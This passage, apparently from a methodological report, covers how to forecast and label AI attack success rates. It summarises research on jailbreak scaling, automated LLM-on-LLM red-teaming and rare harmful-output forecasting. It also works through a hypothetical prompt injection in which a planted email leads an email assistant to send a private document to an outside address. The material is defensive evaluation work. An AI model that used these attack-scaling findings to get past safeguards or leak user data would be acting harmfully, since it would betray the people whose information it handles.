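Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, explain why the long run is so uncertain. They start from the same average over varying requests, without assuming a Beta distribution, and show that the safest requests determine the shape of the curve at large K. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, the surviving share shrinks slowly, as a power of K. If every request has at least some minimum chance of success, the surviving share eventually shrinks much faster, exponentially in K. In their experiments, a strong attack moved a small Llama model from the slow pattern towards the fast one, while a stronger model stayed in the slow pattern under attack.

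A small test provides the least information about requests that never succeeded in it. After 100 attempts without a success, the true success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3%. If it is zero, 1,000 attempts would all fail, but at 3% at least one would almost certainly succeed.

### From a small test to a wide deployment

When a product gets more users, it receives more different queries as well as more attempts at each one. As with alternative routes in an attack tree, one success is enough, so a million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each would produce at least one harmful output 63% of the time. Often the chances are very unequal, and most of the risk comes from a few unusual queries. A test with 1,000 queries will probably not include a kind that turns up once in 100,000.

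Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk from those missing queries by looking at how risk grows among the most dangerous queries in the test. For each query, they measure the chance p that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour, even if the chance is tiny. They then convert p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall in a straight line as the score rises. This expectation comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer queries.

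The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose, for illustration, that the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. These probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so −ln p has fallen to two-thirds of its earlier value. Applying the same factor again gives a probability of 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%, for the riskiest query in 10,000. For the riskiest in 100,000, it gives 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%. An evaluator could therefore predict a noticeable risk from a test that produced no harmful outputs.

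The main experiments used requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues had a model generate up to 100,000 queries for each substance, then treated small subsets as tests and larger ones as deployments. To avoid sampling millions of answers, they mostly calculated the probability that the model would give one specific harmful answer. This takes little compute, but it leaves out every other wording of the same information.

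When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the single riskiest query were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method still did better than fitting a standard distribution to all the scores, which had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk less often (34% of the time, compared with 72%), and underestimates are the more dangerous mistake before a launch.

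A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer would want to know. Jones and colleagues sampled many full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, and checked them for a telltale keyword. They forecast whether the riskiest query would produce an answer containing the keyword more than half the time, and 75% of these forecasts were correct.

The method assumes that queries in deployment come from the same source as those in the test. It does not account for users who change their requests after seeing what the model refuses, as someone attacking the email assistant would. A forecast based on last month's ordinary mail would therefore mainly cover accidental failures rather than deliberate attacks.

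Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line on a logarithmic plot across six factors of ten, twice as far as they checked, although they suggest that forecasting for billions of queries "only requires slightly more extrapolation" on such a plot. In one of their own experiments, the forecasts were slightly too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further.

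### A different attacker

An evaluator may have tested a system with one attacker and want to know how a more capable attacker would do. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, looked for a general relationship between capability and attack success by having language models attack each other. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, covering 29 targets, using four automated attacks meant to resemble the work of human testers. For each pair, they recorded the success rate of the best attack on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each.

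Attackers that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, succeeded more often. Targets that scored higher were harder to attack. To combine the two effects, Panfilov and colleagues convert both scores to log-odds and define the capability gap as the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. For each target, they then fit a straight line between the gap and the log-odds of success. The line becomes an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when converted back to a success rate. The median line across targets is

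log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

An attacker whose score equals the target's would therefore succeed on about 31% of requests. The rate would be 72% with a gap of +1 and 7% with a gap of −1.

The best evidence for the curve is that it predicted results for models left out of the fit. A curve fitted to targets from the Qwen2.5 family came close to the success rates against closed models from Google and OpenAI. However, the closed models all scored higher than every attacker in the study, so they tested only the lower part of the curve.

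Panfilov and colleagues also use the curve to forecast how often human testers will succeed, assuming a person would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. Against a target with a score of 95%, the median line gives a success rate of about 11%. But no people took part in the attacks, so the forecast extrapolates from language models to people as well as from existing targets to future ones. People can also reuse a trick that worked on one request when they try the next, which the four attacks did not do.

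Heavy safety training can make a model much more resistant to attacks than its benchmark score predicts. This happened with four early Llama models, which Panfilov and colleagues left out when they calculated how well the general trend among targets fits. Later Llama models followed the trend again, so the exception came from how the developer trained particular models, which an evaluator could not learn from a benchmark.

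Better attacks also shift the curve. The four attacks already gave curves with different positions and slopes, and a new one could succeed despite a much larger capability gap. The new attacks that CAISI and its British counterpart developed did far better against an unchanged model, and no one could have predicted that improvement from a capability gap. A developer could also train a weak model specifically to attack others, and its general knowledge score would understate the threat.

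The measure of capability is becoming less useful as models approach the top of the scale. In log-odds, the step from 95% to 97% is as large as the step from 50% to 63%, so a few flawed questions in the benchmark could noticeably shift the predicted success rate. The curve is a reasonable guide to whether risk rises or falls when a stronger attacker appears, but a precise success rate would require testing with that attacker.

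### A different environment

Sometimes the surroundings change rather than the attacker. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied this in *Predictive Red Teaming*, using a robot arm that picks up objects from a table. They wanted to predict how often the robot would succeed under new conditions without running it in them, because setting up every condition by hand is slow and expensive.

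Their method starts with camera images from normal operation. An image-editing model changes one thing in each image, such as the lighting or the colour of the table. The researchers then measure how unfamiliar each edited image is by comparing the robot control software's internal representation of it with those of the software's training images. They set a threshold for unfamiliarity so that the share of normal images above it equals the robot's normal failure rate, about 35%. The predicted failure rate for the new condition is the share of edited images above the same threshold.

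They checked the predictions with more than 500 trials on the real robot, covering twelve conditions and two versions of the control software. The predicted and measured success rates differed by 0.10 on average for one version and 0.19 for the other. The method also ranked the conditions fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 (1 would be a perfect match).

Some results would have been hard to guess. Changing the height of the table by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. The method correctly predicted that table height would matter far more.

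Each measured success rate came from only about 20 trials, so chance alone would put it up to 0.09 away from the true rate on average. An average gap of 0.10 is therefore about as small as this experiment could have shown. Majumdar and colleagues describe a gap of 0.19 as roughly within the noise too, which is true for a single condition but not for an average over twelve.

The researchers also repeated the predictions with real images of the changed conditions instead of edited ones. Surprisingly, the average gaps were no smaller, at 0.20 and 0.21. They point out that they had only about 20 real images per condition, compared with 100 edited ones. Even so, the result suggests that the 0.10 was partly luck. The method also can't detect a change that the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object that looks the same.

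Nobody chose these environmental changes, such as the table height, to make the robot fail. An attacker, however, searches for whatever condition works best, including ones that look normal to the system, so a measure of unfamiliarity could miss an attack. A similar method might help predict how the email assistant handles longer messages or another language, but not how it handles someone trying to deceive it.

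### Inferring a total from a checked sample

Evaluators also extrapolate when they have more results than people can check. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which uses its model Claude Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities in widely used software. These are flaws in ordinary programs, not attacks on an AI, but evaluators extrapolate from a checked sample to a total in the same way when they have a large batch of attack results.

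Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that human reviewers had checked 198 of the model's vulnerability reports. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. The researchers wrote that if this held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. The agreement rates may not hold, because Anthropic sent the most severe findings to reviewers first, so the 198 were not a random sample.

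A larger check followed in May. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had rated 6,202 findings in open-source software as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real vulnerabilities, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and projected that nearly 3,900 would be high or critical.

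The lower confirmation rate suggests the April sample was a poor guide to the rest. The two checks are not strictly comparable, because the April figure measures exact agreement on severity and the May figure also counts findings that turned out not to be real. But even among the real vulnerabilities in May, reviewers confirmed only 69% as high or critical, which is hard to reconcile with April's 89% exact agreement.

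The projection of 3,900 combines 1,094 confirmed vulnerabilities with about 2,800 inferred ones. If the 1,752 checked findings had been a random sample, the margin of error on the total would be only about 100 either way. But if reviewers confirmed the remaining 4,450 findings at half the earlier rate, the total would be about 2,500. A margin of error calculated from the sample doesn't account for that possibility, because it depends on how the checked findings were chosen.

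Later figures cannot confirm the projection about high and critical findings from one model, because they cover every severity level and several Claude models. Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard shows that outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November and judged 6,009 of them (94.2%) to be real. Applying that rate to all 37,966 candidates on the dashboard would give about 35,800 real vulnerabilities, but the firms concentrated on the more serious candidates, and nobody knows whether the rate would be as high for the rest.

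Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% counted as "real" includes duplicates and flaws that the software's maintainers will not fix. The November update lowered three of the dashboard's totals, partly because many reported findings were duplicates. An inferred total may therefore count the same flaw more than once.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, counts 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn findings and only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 as patched. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the criticism with the dashboard and concludes that some of the criticism is correct and some misreads Anthropic's numbers. Patches are slow to confirm findings in any case, because a maintainer may take months to fix a real flaw.

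A better and relatively quick check would be to review 200 findings drawn at random from the 4,450 that were unchecked in May. Reviewers could then estimate the confirmation rate for that group to within about 7 percentage points, regardless of how Anthropic had chosen the findings checked earlier.

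## Labelling a figure so that its status is clear

A reader who sees only Anthropic's projected total of nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities cannot know that reviewers had confirmed fewer than a third of them. A good label would show whether anyone ran the system under the stated conditions, what the author assumed, and what new information would change the number.

The word "estimated" does not make a figure's status clear, because statisticians use it for a rate that comes from a sample of real runs and analysts use it for a rate they reasoned out from a diagram. "Untested" is clearer, but the reader still cannot tell whether the figure assumes one message from the attacker or fifty.

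### What existing schemes grade

Security specialists, climate scientists and intelligence analysts have schemes for marking the strength of their evidence. None was designed for attack success rates, but parts of them are worth borrowing.

The closest in subject is ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. The US non-profit MITRE maintains it alongside ATT&CK, its catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS gained a field called Technique Maturity in September 2025. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. "Realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes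 a new filter that lets users sort the catalogue by this field and weigh emerging threats against mature ones.

The field grades the evidence that a technique has worked somewhere, not how often it works or whether anyone has tried it on a particular system. An attack that succeeded once in a thousand tries during a real incident would count as realized, while one that succeeds 95% of the time in a laboratory would only be feasible. The field has no value for an idea that nobody has tried, since even the lowest grade requires a success. That fits the catalogue's purpose, as the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) notes that ATLAS relies on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios. An analyst could therefore find a grade for the technique behind the email assistant's 6% estimate, but that grade would not apply to the estimate itself.

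FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws, has a comparable field called Exploit Maturity that grades how likely attackers are to target a flaw. In version 4, released in November 2023 according to the US National Vulnerability Database, the value is "Attacked" if someone has reported an attack or if tools that simplify one exist. It is "Proof-of-Concept" if only demonstration code is public, and "Unreported" if the assessor knows of none of these. Failed attempts count as attacks, so a flaw can have the highest value even if no attack on it has ever succeeded.

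When the assessor has no reliable information about exploitation, the value of Exploit Maturity in CVSS 4.0 is "Not Defined", which the formula treats as "Attacked". Assuming the worst is sensible for someone deciding what to patch, but it means two flaws can get the same score when one is under attack and nothing is known about the other. A label for a success rate should keep those cases apart by stating when nobody has tested the system. Earlier versions of CVSS had a separate field, Report Confidence, for how sure an assessor could be that the flaw existed. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists it among the fields that FIRST retired.

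#### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two scales, likelihood and confidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines likelihood as the probability of an outcome, with fixed terms such as "likely" for 66% to 100%. Confidence is a judgement about whether a finding is valid. It has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and depends on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. Authors are not supposed to read a confidence level as a probability.

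Neither scale shows whether anyone took a measurement. Likelihood may be based on observations, models or a survey of experts, and the evidence for confidence includes theory and expert judgement. An untested claim can even deserve more confidence than a tested one. If the email assistant has no permission to send mail, an analyst can be highly confident, without running a test, that it will not email the document to a stranger. A test with five failed attempts is a real measurement, but it justifies very little confidence that the success rate is low.

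The more useful idea in Mastrandrea and colleagues' guidance is the traceable account, a written explanation of the evidence and assumptions behind each judgement. Readers can check that explanation, but they can't check the word "medium" on its own. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of later IPCC reports, cites criticism that authors applied the guidance's scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear.

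US intelligence agencies also separate likelihood from confidence, under a directive called ICD 203. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives seven bands of probability. (ODNI revised the standards again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*.) In the 2015 text, "likely" means 55% to 80%, so a 60% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst but "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. A 6% chance is "very unlikely" on both scales, whether someone measured it or guessed it.

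ODNI also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The rule exists because such sentences had confused senior readers, according to a critique that the US National Intelligence University wrote around 2019 and the government later released (NIU, 2024). The critique also found that ICD 203 had never defined the confidence levels, so agencies disagreed about the criteria. Some looked mainly at the quality of sources, while others also considered the number of assumptions or the difficulty of the question. Most products seemed to be rated "moderate", which suggests that the label no longer gave readers much information.

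Another part of ICD 203 is closer to what readers need to know about a success rate. In it, ODNI requires analysts to distinguish their information from their assumptions and judgements, explain what follows if an assumption is wrong, and name signs that would change their conclusion. An analyst who did all this for the 6% would have told the reader most of what matters about it.

### A label for one figure

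The 6% for the email assistant is illustrative. It would be hypothetical if an analyst had studied a real assistant and judged that the same three values described it. The label below shows what that analyst might write, and all its entries are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of figure | Hypothetical. Nobody has run the assistant. |
| Target quantity | The chance that one email from a stranger leads version 1.0, with its normal settings, to send a private document to an outside address |
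| Basis | Structural analysis: 0.5 (retrieves the text) × 0.3 (follows it) × 0.4 (passes the safeguards). One analyst judged all three values. |
| Assumptions | Each value allows for the steps before it. Email is the only route; if a shared document is a second one, the figure rises to about 8%. |
| Range | 1.5% to 19% if the errors in the three values are unrelated; 0.6% to 30% if they are perfectly correlated |
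| Date | 1 December 2026. Redo if the model or safeguards change. |
| Test that would settle it | 300 different planted emails in a simulated inbox, one try each. A try succeeds if the document appears in the outgoing mail. |
| Result once tested | Not yet tested |

An assumption is most useful when the report also states how the estimate would change if the assumption were wrong. Readers who don't know the system can't tell how much "Email is the only route" matters. If there were other routes, the estimate would rise from 6% to 8%, but if the chance of the model following the planted text were 0.6 instead of 0.3, it would double to 12%, so the estimate depends more on that chance.

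The range has two versions because the narrower one assumes that the errors are unrelated, and reporting it alone would hide that assumption. Neither version is a confidence interval from a test, and a careful writer would note this in the label if readers might mistake either for one.

The proposed test has to be large enough to narrow the estimate. With 300 tries and 18 successes, the 95% interval would run from about 4% to 9%, much narrower than either range in the label. With 20 tries and one success, it would run from about 1% to 24%, which is wider than the 1.5% to 19% the analyst started with. A label that proposed 20 tries would look testable, but the test would add almost no information.

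If the owner runs the larger test and 27 of the 300 tries succeed, the last field becomes "9% measured (27 of 300; 95% interval 6% to 13%)". The analyst should leave the original 6% in place, since readers who see both numbers can judge how far to trust the analyst's next estimate. If the analyst revises the estimate before any test, the label needs a new date and a reason for the change. ODNI asks for the same thing when an agency's judgement differs from one it has already published.

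These fields also suit the other kinds of figure. For a measured rate, the basis would be the number of runs and the judge, and the assumptions would include the judge's error rates. For an extrapolated rate, the basis would be the conditions tested and the formula used to extrapolate from them.

### Wording in prose and tables

Few readers will look at the full label, so the sentence containing the number must also show its status, which it can do mostly through the verb. "We observed" and "we measured" fit only a test of the system. "We estimate" fits a hypothetical figure, "we calculate from" an extrapolated one and "suppose" an illustrative one. "Found" and "showed" are risky for anything untested, because most readers will assume that a test took place. Tense also helps to show that an attack has not been run, as in "would succeed" rather than "succeeded".

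| Before | After |
|---|---|
| The attack succeeds 6% of the time. | We estimate, without having run the assistant, that the attack would succeed about 6% of the time. |
| Our analysis found a success rate of 6.09%. | From three judged values, we estimate a success rate of about 6%. |
| Six in every 100 attacks get through. | We estimate a 6% chance that an attack would get through. |
| Ten messages raise the rate to 46%. | If tries are independent, we calculate from our one-message estimate of 6% that ten messages would succeed about 46% of the time. |
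| The attack has a 20% success rate. | We observed 12 successes in 60 attempts (20%). |

An analyst who entered 0.45, 0.33 and 0.41 in a spreadsheet would get 6.09%. The arithmetic is correct, but the decimals suggest more knowledge than a range of 1.5% to 19% allows. Mastrandrea and colleagues give a sensible way to choose the precision. An author should report only the direction of an effect if that is all they know, the order of magnitude if they know it, and a probability only if they have good grounds for one. If all an analyst knows about a new mail filter is that it can only block messages, it is better to write "the filter should lower the success rate" than to give a percentage.

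Writing a hypothetical 6% as "six in every 100 attacks" is a subtler mistake. Writers often turn percentages into counts to make them easier to grasp, but this count implies that 100 attacks took place. Counts are best kept for measured figures, where they also show the size of the test.

Tables mislead more easily than sentences because one heading covers everything in a column. Suppose the owner of the email assistant has tested the current version, which has no filter on outgoing mail, and is considering adding one. A table might list 15%, 80% and 6% in a single column headed "Attack success rate", and a reader would assume that someone had measured all three. The table below uses the same illustrative numbers.

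| Version and attacker | Rate | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current, one message | 15% | Measured | 9 of 60 goals |
| Current, ten messages | about 80% | Extrapolated | The 15%, if all goals are alike and tries are independent |
| Planned, one message | about 6% | Hypothetical | The 15%, times a judged 0.4 chance of passing the filter |

The result in the last row is untested, even though the row includes a measured number, because the planned version does not exist yet and the 0.4 is a judgement. Averaging the column would also be a mistake, as would ranking the two versions without saying that one is untested. A chart can make the same distinction with hollow markers for untested figures and solid markers for measured ones, if the caption explains them.

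The short label should appear wherever the number does, including the abstract, the summary and the caption. Many people read only the abstract, and anyone who copies a chart into a presentation will probably leave out the methods section.

### Examples of good labelling

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* labels its invented numbers well. Its worked calculations need a judge's error rates, which the researchers had not measured. Where the main text refers to these calculations, it calls the rates "hypothetical, not estimates from this study". The appendix that contains them opens with a similar warning and gives another directly after the result that 39.5% of goals could be false successes, so someone who started reading at that calculation would still learn that the inputs were assumptions. The paper is slightly loose in using both "hypothetical" and "illustrative" for the same numbers,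 but either word makes clear that they are not measurements.

The paper also makes the status of its weaker observations clear. It describes the 42% success rate from one researcher's own reading as an informal observation based on subjective judgement, and leaves it out of the bar chart of the automated judges' rates. It reports differences between attacks but doesn't claim that they are statistically significant, because the researchers had not repeated the whole experiment.

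Labels can also show which claims are inferred. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) links 333 techniques from ATT&CK to the ATLAS catalogue. MITRE had published explicit links for only 33 of them. The researchers inferred the rest from similarities in meaning and label them as their own inferences throughout. Without those labels, a hospital might have assumed that MITRE backed all 333 links.

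Forecasts also need clear labels, especially when they come from people who run tests. Failure-First, a research programme on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, published five forecasts for 2027 in its Report 153. The programme has collected 132,182 evaluation results from 190 models, so readers could easily assume that the forecasts came from those tests. The report therefore labels them "predictions, not findings" at the top. One forecast gives a 50% to 65% chance that, by the end of 2027, a public report will document a self-driving car behaving unsafely because of a sticker, projected image or similar visual disturbance.

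Each forecast comes with its evidence, the conditions that would confirm it and the ways it could fail. The report also states that no such incident had been publicly confirmed as of March 2026, that a single analyst made all five forecasts, and that the programme has no earlier set of year-long forecasts to calibrate them against. These details cover nearly every field of the label for the email assistant.

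The labelling is less consistent elsewhere in the report. The website classifies the report as an "Empirical Study", and the summary says that "the question is not whether these incidents will occur", although the report puts the chance that at least one of the five forecasts comes true at only 75% to 85%. The report also labels the 50% to 65% range "medium" confidence, which mixes the two scales that the IPCC tries to keep separate. It plans to score all five forecasts in March 2027, nine months before their deadline. At that point a forecast could be confirmed but not refuted, because the incident could still happen before the deadline.

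### When other people quote the figure

An obvious objection to labelling is that people who quote a figure often take only the number. A slide or news story that repeats the 6% will not include a table of eight fields. On this view, labelling mainly helps careful readers, who would have checked the source anyway.

A number and its status can be written as one phrase, such as "an untested estimate of 6%". A separate disclaimer is lost if nobody copies it along with the number, but someone would have to edit the phrase to remove "untested". *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* uses such a phrase in its conclusion, "informal manual review estimate of 42%". Its abstract similarly gives 96.0% and 2.7% together with the judges that produced them.

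The word "untested" can go in the same phrase as a figure because it states a plain fact about what the analyst did, and readers need no scale to understand it. "A 6% chance, with moderate confidence" is harder to understand because readers must interpret two degrees of certainty at once. NIU describes a 1976 trial in which the US Defense Intelligence Agency gave a percentage for the probability of each judgement and a letter for its confidence in the sources. The agency dropped the scheme, and later attempts to combine likelihood with confidence confused readers.

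The phrase still omits the one-message limit and the shared document, and a determined or careless writer can cut it down to "6%". When the number would do real damage if quoted without its label, it may be better to publish the reasoning without the number. The analyst could tell the owner of the email assistant that a stranger's message has a possible path to the outgoing mail and that nobody has tested whether the safeguards would stop it. That is enough to justify a test, and it contains no percentage to misquote. The analyst can keep the 6% in a dated record and compare it with the test result.

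## What reporting standards require

An analyst who published the 6% for the email assistant without a label would break few existing rules. Several organisations have set out what a report on an AI evaluation should contain, but mainly for people who have run a test. Most of their requirements cover how the evaluator ran the test, and hardly any address whether the evaluator ran one at all. The rules for estimates are fewer and looser, though some would make an untested figure easier to spot.

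### STREAM

The most detailed checklist is STREAM, which covers the reports that AI companies publish with new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, adapted it from an earlier checklist by one of the team and revised it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It applies to benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Many of its criteria also apply to red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, and to uplift studies, but it is not meant to be sufficient for either. McCaslin and colleagues thought extending it to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward, but no version for cybersecurity or for testing safeguards seems to have appeared.

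Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover topics from the threat a test is relevant to, through how the test was built and its results, to what the developer concludes. A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated judges, so no single test has to meet all 28.

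To meet these criteria when reporting a measured attack success rate, the owner of the email assistant would have to name the version tested, list the active safeguards and describe how hard the testers tried to get past them. The owner would also have to give the number of runs, a confidence interval or similar measure of uncertainty and, if a model judged the responses, how well its verdicts agreed with people's. Lastly, the owner would have to state which results would count as strong evidence of danger or safety, and whether those thresholds were chosen before seeing the results.

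No criterion explicitly covers whether a test took place. But an analyst with only a diagram of the assistant would have no runs, tested version or sample response to report, so filling in the checklist honestly would reveal that the figure was hypothetical.

STREAM also calls for some estimates. If a developer tested only an earlier version of a model, it must estimate how that version's capabilities differ from those of the released one to get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues accept any reasonable method, even a brief description in words. The developer must also predict how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. For full marks, it must explain this prediction and say roughly when its models might reach an important risk threshold.

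In the example answer, an invented company predicts that users will get about 1.3 times the current performance within three to four months, and that the next model will reach 1.5 times. The company gives its reasons but no range around either number. STREAM therefore requires an interval for a measured score but not for a forecast, although forecasts are usually less certain.

The criterion on falsification may be the most useful one for estimates. A developer must state what evidence would have changed its conclusion and, for full marks, whether it preregistered this, either publicly or with a credible outside body. In the example, the company told the British and American institutes in advance about five conditions, any three of which would raise the model's risk level. One was that red-teamers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. If they later succeeded 35% of the time, readers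 would know that nobody had moved the threshold to suit the result.

McCaslin and colleagues grade only the reporting, so a badly flawed evaluation can get full marks if the report describes it well enough for outsiders to find the flaws. They also count only what is in the report itself, so a company that leaves out the human scores for a benchmark gets no credit for them, even if the benchmark's original paper includes them. The same rule makes sense for evidence labels.

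### What three model reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers independently graded the reporting on most of the tests. All three researchers then settled any disagreements and invited the companies to object. All three had helped to write STREAM. The model reports came out before STREAM did, so the results provide a baseline but don't show how companies have responded to it.

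Eight of the 23 criteria were met in full by at least one report, eight more were met only in part, and seven were not met by any report. The reports usually met far fewer criteria for any single test. The Gemini report met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for a test, even counting partial credit, and the Opus report met at most 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

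None of the reports gave an example question, full details of how the evaluators had drawn out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would have falsified the company's conclusions. The missing conditions matter most for judging an estimate, because without them outsiders can't tell whether the company's risk judgement depended on the tests.

Reed and colleagues also show how a correctly measured figure can mislead. For its o3 report, OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which each question has one correct choice, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model has to pick every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report might have concluded that the new model was no better at virology. SecureBio published its recommended method after the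 report, so OpenAI could not have flagged the difference.

The Gemini report gave confidence intervals for its virology results but no human scores for comparison, so readers could tell how precise the results were but not whether they were worrying. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, Gemini outperformed experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts took the harder version of the test.

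### Flagging gaps automatically

Checklists depend on someone filling them in. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by collecting published results and flagging what is missing. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed people who produce or use evaluations, and built a system that covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

The system replaces the usual combination of model, benchmark and score with a more exact path. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH becomes an accuracy score on the advanced questions in a 500-question version of MATH, as reported by a particular testing organisation. Four signals then show, for each result, whether the settings needed to repeat the test are available, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result and whether it is comparable with others.

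Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as the temperature. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold about half the time. The system relies on what its sources recorded, so some of the missing details may exist elsewhere.

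These gaps make it harder to spot untested figures. A made-up score would probably lack a temperature setting and an independent replication, but so do nearly all real scores. The signal for who reported a result doesn't help either, because it distinguishes developers from outside evaluators, not tests from estimates. Reuel and colleagues draw on a collection of records of evaluation runs, so their system is built on the assumption that a run took place. They leave commitments made before a test to separate preregistration systems.

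### Minimum lists from governments

A much shorter list comes from Canada's department for innovation, science and economic development. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that every evaluator should at least state:

- what the evaluation is for and which uses it applies to
- what they measured and how
- which system they tested and with what settings
- the limitations and statistical uncertainty of the results
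- any conflicts of interest

Most of these requirements would also suit a hypothetical figure. An analyst describing the method behind the 6% would have to write that it came from multiplying three values estimated by judgment, which is what readers most need to know. The item on conflicts of interest would be a good addition to the label in the previous section, because a company that sells the email assistant has a reason to prefer low estimates.

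The advice on uncertainty fits less well. ISED recommends confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives an interval of 74% to 89%. The 6% has only a range based on judgment, 1.5% to 19%, and an analyst trying to comply might present it as a confidence interval.

The guidance that governments have jointly agreed on mostly does not cover attack success rates. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, to record every change to the procedure, and to check automated judges against people on a representative sample. But it excludes red-teaming, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, and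 several of these exclusions apply to a test of how often attacks hijack the email assistant.

#### What evaluators can keep private

Reports on attacks can't disclose everything, since a full account of a successful attack would help people repeat it. ISED recommends sharing such details only with the developer, governments or other trusted bodies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, proposes three levels of disclosure in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The public would generally see the research question, the models tested, how the evaluators calculated their results, the main findings and the limitations. Trusted experts would also see full threat models, and only those responsible for a model's safety would see its specific vulnerabilities.

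None of this justifies hiding whether a figure came from a test. An attacker learns very little from the label "untested", and both documents list general methods and limitations among the things to publish. Under STREAM, a developer can also withhold sensitive details without losing marks if an independent body confirms having seen them. The same arrangement could work for an estimate, with an outside reviewer confirming that the reasoning exists and when the analyst wrote it.

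Some experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum wanted companies to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Outsiders need more detail to check such a claim, and the details are less likely to help an attacker. A claim that attacks rarely succeed is also reassuring, but publishing the failed attacks could still show an attacker which defences to work around.

### NIST on assumptions and uncertainty

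NIST's AI 800-2 covers the statistics in more detail, along with how to choose, run and report automated benchmark tests. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST released the first draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The practices are voluntary, and there seems to be no final version yet. The international guidance from July builds on the draft.

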